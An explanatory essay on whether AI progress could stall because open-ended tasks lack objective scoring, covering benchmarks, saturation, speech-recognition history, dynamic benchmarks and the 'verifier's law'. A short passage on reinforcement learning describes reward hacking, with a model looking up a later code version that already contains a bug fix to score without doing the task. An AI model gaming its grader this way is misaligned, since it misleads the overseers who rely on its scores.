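# Could machine-learning progress stall because complex tasks cannot be evaluated objectively?

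## What objective evaluation is and what research uses it for

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire abilities from data or practice instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers make progress largely by trying many variants of a method and keeping those that score better, so they need a way of scoring. This is easy for some tasks. Everyone who correctly counts the territory on a Go board gets the same answer about who won. It is harder to judge whether somebody has designed a great board game, because one must first decide what makes a game great. Perhaps it should be fun, but people disagree about what is fun. This contrast comes from *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the text of a 2019 talk by Ought, an organisation that ran experiments on getting reliable answers to hard questions. Developers now want AI systems to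 do research, plan strategy and write well, which look more like designing a good game than like winning at Go. Some people therefore expect progress in machine learning to slow or even stall.

Objective evaluation means scoring by a fixed procedure whose result does not depend on who applies it. An open-ended task is one in which deciding what counts as success is part of the work. Ought contrasts observing whether Bob bought a book, which is easy, with judging whether it was the book that would help him most, which is much harder. Someone who wanted to help Bob might still count sales, for lack of a better measure, as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one cares about. Ought's example of a bad proxy is the time people spend on Facebook's news feed, which goes up when people keep scrolling, whether or not they see anything of value. Time spent is an objective measure,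 since any two people who read the logs will get the same number, but it can still be the wrong thing to measure.

Researchers do most of their scoring with benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing systems. A simple one is MNIST, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use as an illustration. It consists of small grey images of handwritten digits, and the system has to name each digit. Every image carries a label that researchers treat as correct, and such labels or answers are the ground truth. For a system $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is the average error

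$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What researchers want to know is the error on new images of the same kind. The score is a good estimate of it if the test images played no part in building the system, if they are independent samples from the same source, and if there are enough of them. Current methods get about 99.87% of MNIST right, so the benchmark no longer separates the best systems from one another. The field calls this saturation.

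Even a sound score measures performance only on the problem tested. In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite dataset can represent something as broad as "language understanding", though researchers often read benchmark results as if one could.

Objective evaluation does not always require ground truth. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) deals with optimisation problems that have no known correct answer. A computer can still run each proposed solution, check that it satisfies the constraints and measure how good it is. Similarly, one can compare the lengths of two delivery routes without knowing the shortest possible route.

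### Degrees of objectivity

Tasks do not fall into two classes, "easy to verify" and "hard to verify". *9 Kinds of Hard to Verify Tasks* likens this usual split to sorting all birds into ravens and non-ravens.

Verifiers, procedures that check whether a proposed solution is correct, are among the strictest forms of objective evaluation. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) mentions calculators; the proof assistant Lean, which checks mathematical proofs mechanically; and unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as it should. Unit tests are a little less strict than Lean because, although they give everyone the same result, someone has to choose what to test.

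Agreement among experts comes next. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they applied to the human contestants. They drew on decades of practice in grading such papers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, observes in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that the grading went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was. Epoch AI also suggests entering AI work in short-story contests and for best-paper awards, where the judges' standards are looser. One person's taste is furthest from the proof checker.

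*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) argues that clear success criteria narrow the questions one can study, and accepts some loss of objectivity in order to use richer tasks. Its evaluators attribute the agents' failures to a lack of creativity and judgment, but acknowledge that their own expectations could have affected the results.

### Choosing methods and training models

Evaluation has two uses in machine learning, and the lack of a good test does different damage in each.

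One use of objective evaluation is research feedback, which is information about whether a change made a system better. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues) describes the usual routine: researchers train a model with the new method, test it on data they have held back, and compare the result with earlier work. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a small example. Contestants train a small language model on eight graphics processors until its error in predicting held-back text falls to a set level, and the fastest run holds the record. Anyone can test an idea by editing the code and timing a run, so contestants don't have to agree on which ideas are deep. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One record came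 from switching to a newly released software library, which gave a 30% speedup. Another introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting the network during training, which the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 later adopted.

An AI agent can run this loop by itself. In AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the agent edits a training script, trains for about five minutes and keeps the change only if the error falls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the method succeeds because a single number requires no interpretation.

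The other use of evaluation is to train the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model toward those that score higher. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a software project with a bug and a set of failing unit tests. The model attempts a repair and a grader runs the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and three of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.375. In its simplest form, a common type of algorithm compares each attempt's score with that average, so it pushes the model toward each success with a weight of 0.625 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.375. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted tasks on which the model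 succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

A single task and grader can serve both purposes, but training requires more of the grader. To choose between two finished models, a laboratory needs a modest number of judgments and can pay experts to make them. Training needs far more scores, so each must be cheap. It also rewards the model for exploiting any weakness it finds in the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, as a top concern. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. So even if a task is out of reach for reinforcement learning, researchers could still find out, slowly and at some expense, whether their models were improving at it.

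### Stopped, slowed and unseen progress

A claim that progress will stall can mean that progress will stop, slow, or continue without anyone being able to see it. People often confuse these meanings, which have different consequences.

Progress stops if researchers can no longer tell better variants from worse ones and keep changes at random. Something like this happened on a small scale when METR (2026) set AI agents to improve the speedrun code. The logs for two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, showed a series of gains, but when METR reran the models' final code, it was no better than the code they had started from. Training times vary from run to run, and the agents had kept changes that happened to get lucky runs. METR could expose the error by repeating the measurement, which is not always possible with an open-ended task.

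Progress slows if the feedback gets worse but still carries some information. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts in their judgment about experiments, hid the scoring rule in four of its tasks and told the models only that a score existed. Their measured performance fell by roughly half, although with four tasks neither of the two models' drops was statistically significant. In almost every run the models built their own test. With the rule visible, Opus 4.5 scored 0.14 on the paper's scale and the newer Opus 5.0, on a higher effort setting, scored 1.12, so the difference between the models was much larger than the drop from hiding the rule. Both models lost a similar proportion, so *TasteVal* found no evidence that performance grows at a different rate when the rule is hidden. If that held generally, the lack of a score would delay AI researchers by a fixed time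 (one doubling period, for a loss of half) without slowing the rate of growth. Two models and four tasks are far too few to establish this.

Progress can also go unnoticed. *Three Years of Progress in 500 Lines of Code* reports an attempt to get 12 language models, released over three years, to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs argue about which digit an image contains. The programs reveal one pixel at a time to a judge that sees only six pixels. On a pass-or-fail test, almost every attempt fails until GPT-5, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. When scored on a list of 14 requirements, however, the models improve from GPT-3.5 onward. Some of the later failures came very close to passing, with errors such as a missing minus sign that made the two programs cooperate instead of compete. The study covered a single task, with three attempts per model and a published experiment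 to copy, so it is better evidence that progress can go unnoticed than that it often does.

Benchmarks can also make models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI's *How Close Is AI to Taking My Job* points out that benchmarks have to run automatically and often, which restricts them to clean, closed tasks. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that they probably overstate what AI can do on long projects, because they seldom include tasks that are hard to grade, and models seem to be worse at those tasks.

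### Why a task may resist objective scoring

Much research has no ready score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) assembled 100 tasks from real research papers. Thirty had an explicit numerical target. In the other 70, the environment gave the agent no indication of whether it was making progress. The split depends on which papers were chosen, but METR likewise notes that many parts of AI research do not consist of improving an existing number.

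Sometimes there is no agreed standard for judging a task. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success on open-ended tasks as ambiguous and many-sided, with several valid outputs that each satisfy part of a request. Even programming can have this problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions will pass the same unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Two good engineers might well rank those solutions differently.

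In other cases the standard is clear enough but the outcome takes years to arrive. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a system for research in machine-learning theory, gives the example of "sleeping beauties", scientific papers whose importance the field recognises only long after publication. A reviewer can often check right away whether a step in such a paper is correct, but the paper's value to science may not be clear for years.

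The grader may also know less than the system. Ought imagines a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because of the risk of complications, and another says it will pay for itself within ten years. The patient is asking because they know too little about the surgery, so they probably can't tell which expert is right. The same problem makes it hard to test tools that help graders. According to the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a fair trial of an AI assistant for graders needs realistic tasks that people cannot judge unaided, and some ground truth to show whether the assistant helped. Such tasks are scarce because ground truth is usually missing where people cannot judge.

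Finally, a task may be too long or too expensive to repeat. METR's example is a new method for pretraining, the large initial stage of building a language model. A developer may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to see the method's effect at full scale, though small trial runs offer a cheaper proxy. *Tracking Difficulty with Feature Portfolios* also reports that the time an expert needs for a task, a common yardstick, is getting harder to measure as tasks grow longer. In such cases the score may be objective but take too much time or money to obtain. For this reason, one commenter on *9 Kinds of Hard to Verify Tasks* expects AI to master tasks that are expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-check ones.

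People who accept all of this still disagree about what it means for progress. Some think that progress on open-ended abilities will weaken and may stall, because researchers cannot reliably improve what they cannot score. Others expect rapid progress to continue where results are easy to check and to lag elsewhere. Their position is close to the "verifier's law" in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, which is based on five properties of checkable tasks. A third group thinks that less strict kinds of evaluation can substitute for objective ones, such as rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading an open-ended answer) and model judges (AI models that score other models' work). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys work that already uses rubric scores to train models on tasks that no program can check.

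## The case that progress stalls without objective evaluation

People who expect progress on open-ended abilities to weaken or stall seldom lay out their reasoning in full. Their case has five premises, the fifth of which is the conclusion:

1. Machine-learning research advances by comparing many variants of a method and keeping the better ones.
2. Comparing many variants takes a signal that is fast, cheap and agreed.
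3. The abilities developers now want, such as research judgment and strategy, lack such a signal.
4. The substitutes, such as expert opinion and model judges, are too noisy, too expensive or too easy to game.
5. So progress on these abilities slows toward a halt.

Different people support different parts of this argument. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, supports the first in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which calls competition on leaderboards (public rankings of systems by score) the main way machine learning has advanced. The linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho provide most of the support for the second. Lambert (2026) addresses the third in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writing that raising a score is expensive, but that people know how to do it much better than they know how to create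 meaningful tests at the frontier. Hardt also has doubts about the substitutes, especially model judges.

Hardly anyone claims outright that progress will stall. Most of these writers warn that progress will suffer if nobody finds a good enough way to measure the new abilities. Their premises support a slowdown, but progress would halt only if researchers learned nothing from the substitutes for objective evaluation, or if the cost of telling two variants apart grew faster than the available funding.

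### Speech recognition before and after a shared score

The best-known historical evidence comes from American research on machine translation and speech recognition. Liberman, of the University of Pennsylvania, recounted this history in 2017.

In 1966 a committee chaired by John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, reported to the US government that human translators were faster, cheaper and more accurate than machines. It saw no prospect of useful machine translation any time soon. In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal, objecting to the field's methods as much as to its results. He complained that researchers built a system, demonstrated it and moved on, and the next group learned nothing it could rely on. He thought funders were paying for glamour and sometimes for deceit.

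Funding continued at first. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, supported a programme called Speech Understanding Research until the mid-1970s. Liberman dates the gap in funding that followed from 1975 to 1986.

Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, ended the gap with a design that answered Pierce's complaint. All teams worked on the same defined task with the same training data. A neutral body, the US standards agency now called NIST, scored the results and withheld the test recordings until the day of the official tests. A team that had never heard the recordings and did not control the scoring could hardly fake a good result. According to the abstract of a talk at the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the evaluations began as an attempt to guard against fraud. People came to call the design the common task method.

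The early tasks were narrow. Speakers read sentences aloud on restricted subjects, with vocabularies that ranged from 1,000 to 64,000 words. The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with a human one and counts the words that the system substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$). It then divides by the number of words $N$ in the human transcript:

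$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

This score is objective, and the program computes it in seconds.

Many researchers disliked the regime at first, but Liberman recalls that some who had objected to official tests were soon testing themselves every hour. They could do this because scoring was automatic and they had the program. Someone who runs a test every hour of a forty-hour week gets about a thousand results in six months. The researchers, whom Pierce had called mad inventors in his 1969 letter, now tried small changes and kept the ones that worked.

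Error rates then fell by a fairly steady percentage each year. If the yearly reduction is $r$, an initial error $e_0$ becomes

$$e_t = e_0 (1 - r)^t$$

after $t$ years. At 10% a year, to take a round figure, the error halves about every six and a half years, and a system that starts with 40% of words wrong reaches about 3% after 25 years. No single improvement has to be impressive. Researchers do have to recognise each small one, and that is hard to do by watching demonstrations.

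### What else changed in 1986

Liberman's story fits the first two premises well but doesn't prove them, because funding and measurement returned at the same time. DARPA was not paying for speech research during the gap, so one would expect slow progress in those years with or without a shared test.

Computers and data improved as well. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a summary of *Human Language Technology*, Liberman and Wayne's 2020 history. It credits the common task method together with ambitious numerical goals, strong multiyear funding, increasingly large and varied language datasets, and rapidly increasing computing power. Nobody ran a second programme with the same money and computers but no shared score, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

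The programme that DARPA abandoned in the 1970s already had a numerical target. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, a secondary source, gives the target as a vocabulary of about 1,000 words with less than 10% error in meaning. So a numerical target alone was not enough to save the field. Wayne added common data, a neutral scorer and tests that researchers could repeat as often as they liked. Some research did continue after DARPA's funding ended, since IBM had a speech group under Frederick Jelinek from 1972.

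A benchmark can also reduce support for a field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed the leading AI systems doing no better than simple statistical methods, and that this result helped bring on an "AI winter" in which interest and funding declined for 25 years. This is hard to reconcile with the strong government support for speech and language research over the same period. Perhaps both accounts are partly right, and the benchmark led funders to move money from one kind of method to another. Directing money toward methods that work is a large part of the purpose of evaluation.

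Useful products took some 25 years to arrive, even though feedback was about as fast, easy to obtain and widely agreed on as it could be. Proponents of the stall argument can reply that a field with nothing to sell needs a score more than most, because it has no customers to tell it whether it is improving. That seems right, but slow progress on an open-ended task today would still be weak evidence of bad feedback, since progress can be slow even when feedback is excellent.

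The argument's weakest step is from speech recognition to other tasks. Speech recognition is easy to score because it has a natural right answer, the words the speaker said. Liberman's history shows the field doing well after it adopted a score. It does not include a field that had plenty of money, computers and talent, pursued an ability nobody could score, and made no progress. The argument needs such a case, and the years from 1975 to 1986 are a poor substitute for one.

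According to the talk at AAAS, the common task method may have helped most by letting more people into the field and speeding up communication between them. If so, part of the benefit came from sharing, and researchers can share their work even where they cannot agree on a score.

### Donoho's three practices

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, extends this idea into a general account of why some fields move fast. Rapid progress requires researchers to share data, share code that lets a stranger rerun the entire experiment, and compete in challenges, each with a public dataset, a numerical measure of performance and a leaderboard. Where all three practices are routine, a researcher can start running a modified version of another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho thinks this explains progress in machine learning better than any particular invention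 does, and that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, some other method would have improved in much the same way.

Donoho supports the claim with examples that each lack one practice. Exploratory data analysis often has shared data and code but no defined task, so a large audience has nothing to compete on. Teams in the $1 million Netflix challenge had common data and a common score but did not widely share code, so they could not build on one another's methods. In clinical research, privacy rules keep most researchers from accessing patient data. Donoho says progress in such fields seems notably slower.

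Donoho has almost 50 years of experience in data-driven computing, and his judgment is plausible, but he does not measure rates of progress. The fields also differ in many other ways. Clinical research, for example, is slow partly because patients take time to get better or worse.

Donoho's thesis supports the stall argument only partly. A field without an agreed score would lack one of the three practices but could keep the other two. He estimates that progress on each problem would have been much smaller without that practice, which is a slowdown rather than a stall. He also warns against crediting challenges with everything. The winning entry in a close contest may be a collection of random tweaks that came out ahead by luck, and it takes a community of critics with access to the code to find that out. So even in fields with scores, part of the evaluation is done by experts reading each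 other's work.

The leading AI companies have advanced quickly while keeping the data and code behind their strongest models private, so they seem to be an exception to the thesis. However, employees within a company can share data and code with each other, so each company may be a small version of the open exchange that Donoho describes.

One of Donoho's examples shows that organisers can sometimes create the missing signal themselves. Stephen Ruberg and co-authors wanted better methods for finding which groups of patients respond differently to a drug. Data from real trials doesn't identify the true groups, so the organisers wrote mathematical models of patients, generated artificial data from them and kept the details secret. They therefore knew the right answer, which more than 100 competitors tried to recover. Organisers can do this wherever they can simulate the thing they care about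 well enough, but it is much less clear how to simulate a field of science to test someone's taste in research questions.

### Hardt's question and Yao's second half

The modern version of the argument starts from the success of benchmarks, which Hardt calls "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise researchers to lock test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tested models against them thousands of times. The benchmarks still worked, at least in the sense that a model that ranked higher on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually ranked higher on other image data too.

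Hardt sees three ways in which language models have changed evaluation. First, developers now train on much of the internet, so nobody knows which models have trained on material like the test, and a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared. Second, benchmarks now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones. The third problem, which Hardt calls existential, is that researchers run out of ways to test new models as these become more capable than the people evaluating them. Models used as judges are biased in their own favour. Hardt then asks whether the progress that benchmarks used to drive will "grind to a halt".

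Hardt leaves the question open. Evaluators can allow for better preparation by giving every model the same practice material before the test. The essay ends by calling for a proper science of benchmarks. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine summarized Hardt's view as being that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not unfixable.

Part of Hardt's own history counts against the first premise. For some years developers improved language models mainly by increasing data, model size and computing power together. The models' error in predicting the next word fell at a rate developers could forecast, and new abilities appeared as it fell. Predicting the next word is an objective task with unlimited ground truth. If research judgment or good writing improves as a by-product of training on something else, developers can make progress on it without comparing model variants on that skill. They would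 still want to know that it had improved, but that takes far fewer evaluations than a search over thousands of variants.

Yao (2025), in *The Second Half*, gives evaluation similar importance but is much more optimistic. In what Yao calls the first half of AI, new methods mattered more than new tests. For example, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, has more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation contest used to demonstrate its performance has about 1,300. Yao believes that reinforcement learning on language models has since become a general recipe for software, mathematics and even creative writing. In Yao's view, the hard part now is deciding what to train a model to do and how to measure real progress, so evaluation becomes more important than training.

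Yao gives advice about where to put effort and does not predict a stall. But if the recipe is as general as Yao thinks, the lack of a good test may be the main obstacle to improving an ability. Whoever builds the test can also expect rapid improvement soon afterward, which is a strong incentive to build it.

### Saturated benchmarks in 2026

By 2026, many existing tests could no longer distinguish between the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, with higher rates among the older ones. Benchmarks curated by experts held out longer. Keeping the test data private did not delay saturation, which is surprising if one thinks cheating is its main cause.

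Some recent benchmark scores are at or near the maximum. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The company's previous model scored 83.0%. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

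ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the organisation's standard set-up and 99.9% under another. In the standard set-up, which is the same for all companies, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for the purpose. ARC Prize publishes both scores because the first compares models under equal conditions and the second measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The games' rules and scoring are completely objective, but Astra's score still differs by 37 points depending on how the evaluator chooses to handle memory.

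A benchmark saturates because models have improved at it. Researchers can then no longer use it to measure further progress, but this is a problem only until someone supplies a harder test. The stall argument therefore depends on whether harder tests are becoming too slow or too expensive to make.

There is some reason to worry that benchmarks can't keep up with models. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, the host says that most benchmarks last a few months, that very good ones last a year or two, and that some now cost millions of dollars to build. A team that spends six months on a test may find it solved on the day of release. The two benchmark developers in the discussion are less worried. Greg Burnham calls the present almost a golden age of benchmarking, because capable models give benchmarks more to measure. He cites GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, which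 lasted about two years even though a new kind of model arrived in that time. Tom Adamczewski expects spending on benchmarks to rise with everything else in the industry, and guesses that AI already makes building them twice as fast.

OpenAI's own figures support them to some extent. Besides the perfect score on ExploitBench, the company reported that Astra scored 39.0% on a new version made from 20 flaws found in the previous three months. Some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit under the rules, so the highest possible score could be below 100%. Astra also had plenty of room to improve on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, where it scored 57.9%, and on GeneBench Pro, a science benchmark, where it scored 37.1%.

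Much of the saturation may come from how people score the tests. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-examines published runs on eight benchmarks for AI agents. Most such benchmarks reduce a long run to a single pass or fail. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the ten best systems differ when ranked by contest score but tie when judged only on whether they beat the median human, although nearly half the runs did beat that human. In a repeat of Terminal-Bench, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests discarded. Hu proposes giving graded credit on existing tasks.

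Graded credit works when the task produces a quantity, such as a speed or a contest score. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Adamczewski developed, is also limited to tasks with a precise goal. The AI system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and it can check its output against the original any number of times. The programs can range from ten lines of code to tens of millions, so the benchmark will not run out of harder tasks soon. Adamczewski points out that the task defines precisely what the program has to do. The benchmark can scale because of that precision, which open-ended tasks lack. ARC Prize likewise describes its games as closed-ended, and is still working out how to evaluate open-ended innovation.

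The evidence on saturation therefore has little bearing on the third premise, because it concerns tests that always had agreed answers. Developers seem able to keep replacing those tests, at rising cost, but abilities for which there are no agreed answers remain about as hard to evaluate as before.

### Benchmarks rebuilt around a model's errors

One response to saturation is a dynamic benchmark, which is repeatedly rebuilt around whatever current models get wrong. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proved that the simplest version can stall after three rounds. This result is the nearest thing in the debate to a mathematical proof of a stall.

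The setting is classification, where every example has a correct label. In each round, researchers train a model on the current data. Annotators then find the examples the model gets wrong, and the organisers mix these in equal parts with the original data and the errors from all earlier rounds. Training is never perfect and leaves an error of up to $\epsilon$ on the data the researchers were given. The final prediction is a majority vote of the models from all rounds.

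Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1% and the original data are representative. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of examples. Half the data for the second round consist of those errors. Since the second model is wrong on at most 1% of the whole mixture, it is wrong on at most 2% of either half. So both models are wrong together on at most 2% of 1% of all examples, or 0.02%. The third round's mixture has three parts, and by the same reasoning the third model is wrong on at most 3% of each. It therefore shares at most 0.03% with the first model and 0.06% with the second. A vote among the three goes wrong only where at least two of them do, so the final error is at most

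$$2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2$$

or 0.11% in this example, about a ninth of what a single model achieves.

After that the guarantee stops improving, because each new batch of errors dilutes the earlier ones. If the mixture has 20 equal parts, a model with 1% error overall could be wrong on 20% of any one part. With 100 parts, it could be wrong on every example in one of them. Later models can therefore fail on examples that earlier models got right. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any way of weighting the data and the votes, there are cases in which the final error is at least $\epsilon^2/8$.

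The theorem is weaker than the word "stall" suggests. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the floor is a little over one error in 100,000, which most developers would be happy to reach. It is also a worst-case result, so a lucky project might avoid the bad sequences of models. To see how often such sequences arise, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 50 times on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They had removed every example that their base model got wrong, so a perfect score was possible. The runs still levelled off above zero error, and those that did badly early on usually continued to do badly. The models were small, and the simulation had no human annotators.

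The theorem also assumes that annotators find all of a model's mistakes and that the supply of data is unlimited, which strengthens the negative result because real projects should do worse. More elaborate designs do better. Shirali and colleagues consider one that runs three rounds, combines the models by vote, feeds the combined model's errors into another three rounds, then repeats this step once. These nine rounds reduce the error to the order of $\epsilon^3$, or about one in a million when $\epsilon$ is 1%. The rounds have to run in sequence, which takes time, and Shirali and colleagues know of no real project that has gone beyond 20 rounds.

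Every example in these results has a right answer, so none of them depends on a lack of objective evaluation. A further result, about disagreement between annotators, comes closest to open-ended tasks. Suppose annotators cannot agree about a tenth of the examples and label them more or less at random between two classes. Any model will then appear to be wrong on about half of these, or 5% of all examples. If it makes real mistakes on another 1%, five-sixths of the "errors" that go into the next round are noise. Shirali and colleagues show that, when the share of random labels exceeds $\epsilon$, randomly labeled examples soon make up a substantial part of the benchmark, and models trained on it may get worse at everything else.

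This gives the fourth premise a mechanism. When experts disagree about some cases, a search for a model's failures tends to find those cases, and searching harder makes the problem worse. This affects benchmarks that grow by collecting apparent errors. Organisers could avoid much of the problem by asking several annotators about each example and dropping examples they can't agree on, but on an open-ended task that might mean dropping most of the interesting ones.

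### Scientists' backlog of untested ideas

If checking limits progress, the effect should appear first where AI has sped up other work. There is some evidence of this in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and wanted more help verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

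Others at Google have the same concern. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed scientists have a growing backlog, and describes a gap between what scientists can predict or design and what they can validate.

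A backlog can grow even as progress speeds up. A laboratory that used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight might, with AI, think of 20 and test nine. Its backlog would then grow by 11 a month instead of two, but it would still learn slightly more than before. The scientists surveyed were reporting on their backlogs, and a longer backlog is partly a sign that ideas have become easier to generate.

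What the bottleneck does is cap the gain. If testing takes a fraction $c$ of the time in a project, and AI makes the rest $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{c + (1 - c)/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/c$. A laboratory that spends half its time on testing can at most double its speed, however good its AI becomes at the other half. To go faster it has to make the tests themselves faster, with robots, simulations or better instruments.

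Most of these hypotheses could be tested objectively by an experiment that scientists have not yet had the time or money to run. The survey is therefore evidence that scientists need a fast, cheap signal even in fields where they agree on what would settle the question. It gives no information about abilities for which they do not agree. A laboratory studying those abilities could not shorten its backlog by buying more equipment, because the scientists would first have to decide what counted as a result.

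## The case that progress continues but only where results can be checked

Jason Wei, an AI researcher who has built two fairly popular language-model benchmarks, expects progress to be uneven but not to stall. In July 2025 he proposed the "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily people or programs can check the results. He added that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. If so, AI should become much better at checkable tasks than at others, a pattern people in the field call "jagged" ability.

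The law builds on the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one quickly. By contrast, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. And anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. When answers are easy to check, a computer can make huge numbers of guesses and keep the good ones.

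### AlphaEvolve

Wei's main example of guessing and checking is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores a program's output. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the versions that score well become the starting point for the next round.

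Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the AlphaEvolve system on 67 mathematical problems. They usually had it write programs that search for a solution, instead of writing the solution directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates with little computation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that in an earlier trial on more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

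One problem is to find the smallest regular hexagon that can hold 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1. AlphaEvolve fitted them into a hexagon with sides of about 3.93. *DeltaEvolve* (2026), which describes a similar system, explains how a program can check such a packing. Two convex shapes are separate exactly when a straight line can pass between them, and for a pair of regular hexagons the program needs to try at most six directions for that line. Eleven hexagons make 55 pairs, so 330 tests are enough. Another 396 tests check that all 66 corners lie inside the six sides of the outer hexagon. A computer can do all this in a fraction of a second and then rank the valid packings by the side length of the outer hexagon.

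Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that is this easy to check. But the program can confirm only that one packing is smaller than another, not that it is the smallest possible, so a "solved" problem may still have a better answer. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) reports a better packing of the same 11 hexagons.

### The five properties

Wei divides verifiability into five properties: objective truth, fast checking, checking at scale, low noise and continuous (or graded) reward.

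Objective truth means everyone agrees on what a good solution is. When people disagree, the same answer gets different scores from different graders. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that the random variation in the reward grows in proportion to the disagreement. Suppose graders score an answer 1 or 0, and a share $p$ of them would give it a 1. A single grader's score then has variance $p(1-p)$. This is 0.09 if 90% of graders approve, and it peaks at 0.25 if they are evenly split, when training is equally likely to reward or punish the answer.

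Fast checking, which for Wei means a few seconds, lets a model learn from more attempts. A program that takes two seconds per check can score 43,200 attempts a day, while a test that lasts a day can score one. Wei thinks speed of iteration is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than the physical one.

A thousand computers running the two-second program in parallel can score 43 million attempts a day. Georgiev and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve runs with two to 20 parallel threads on one problem. The 20-thread runs beat the best published result much sooner, but they cost more because they made more calls to the language model in total.

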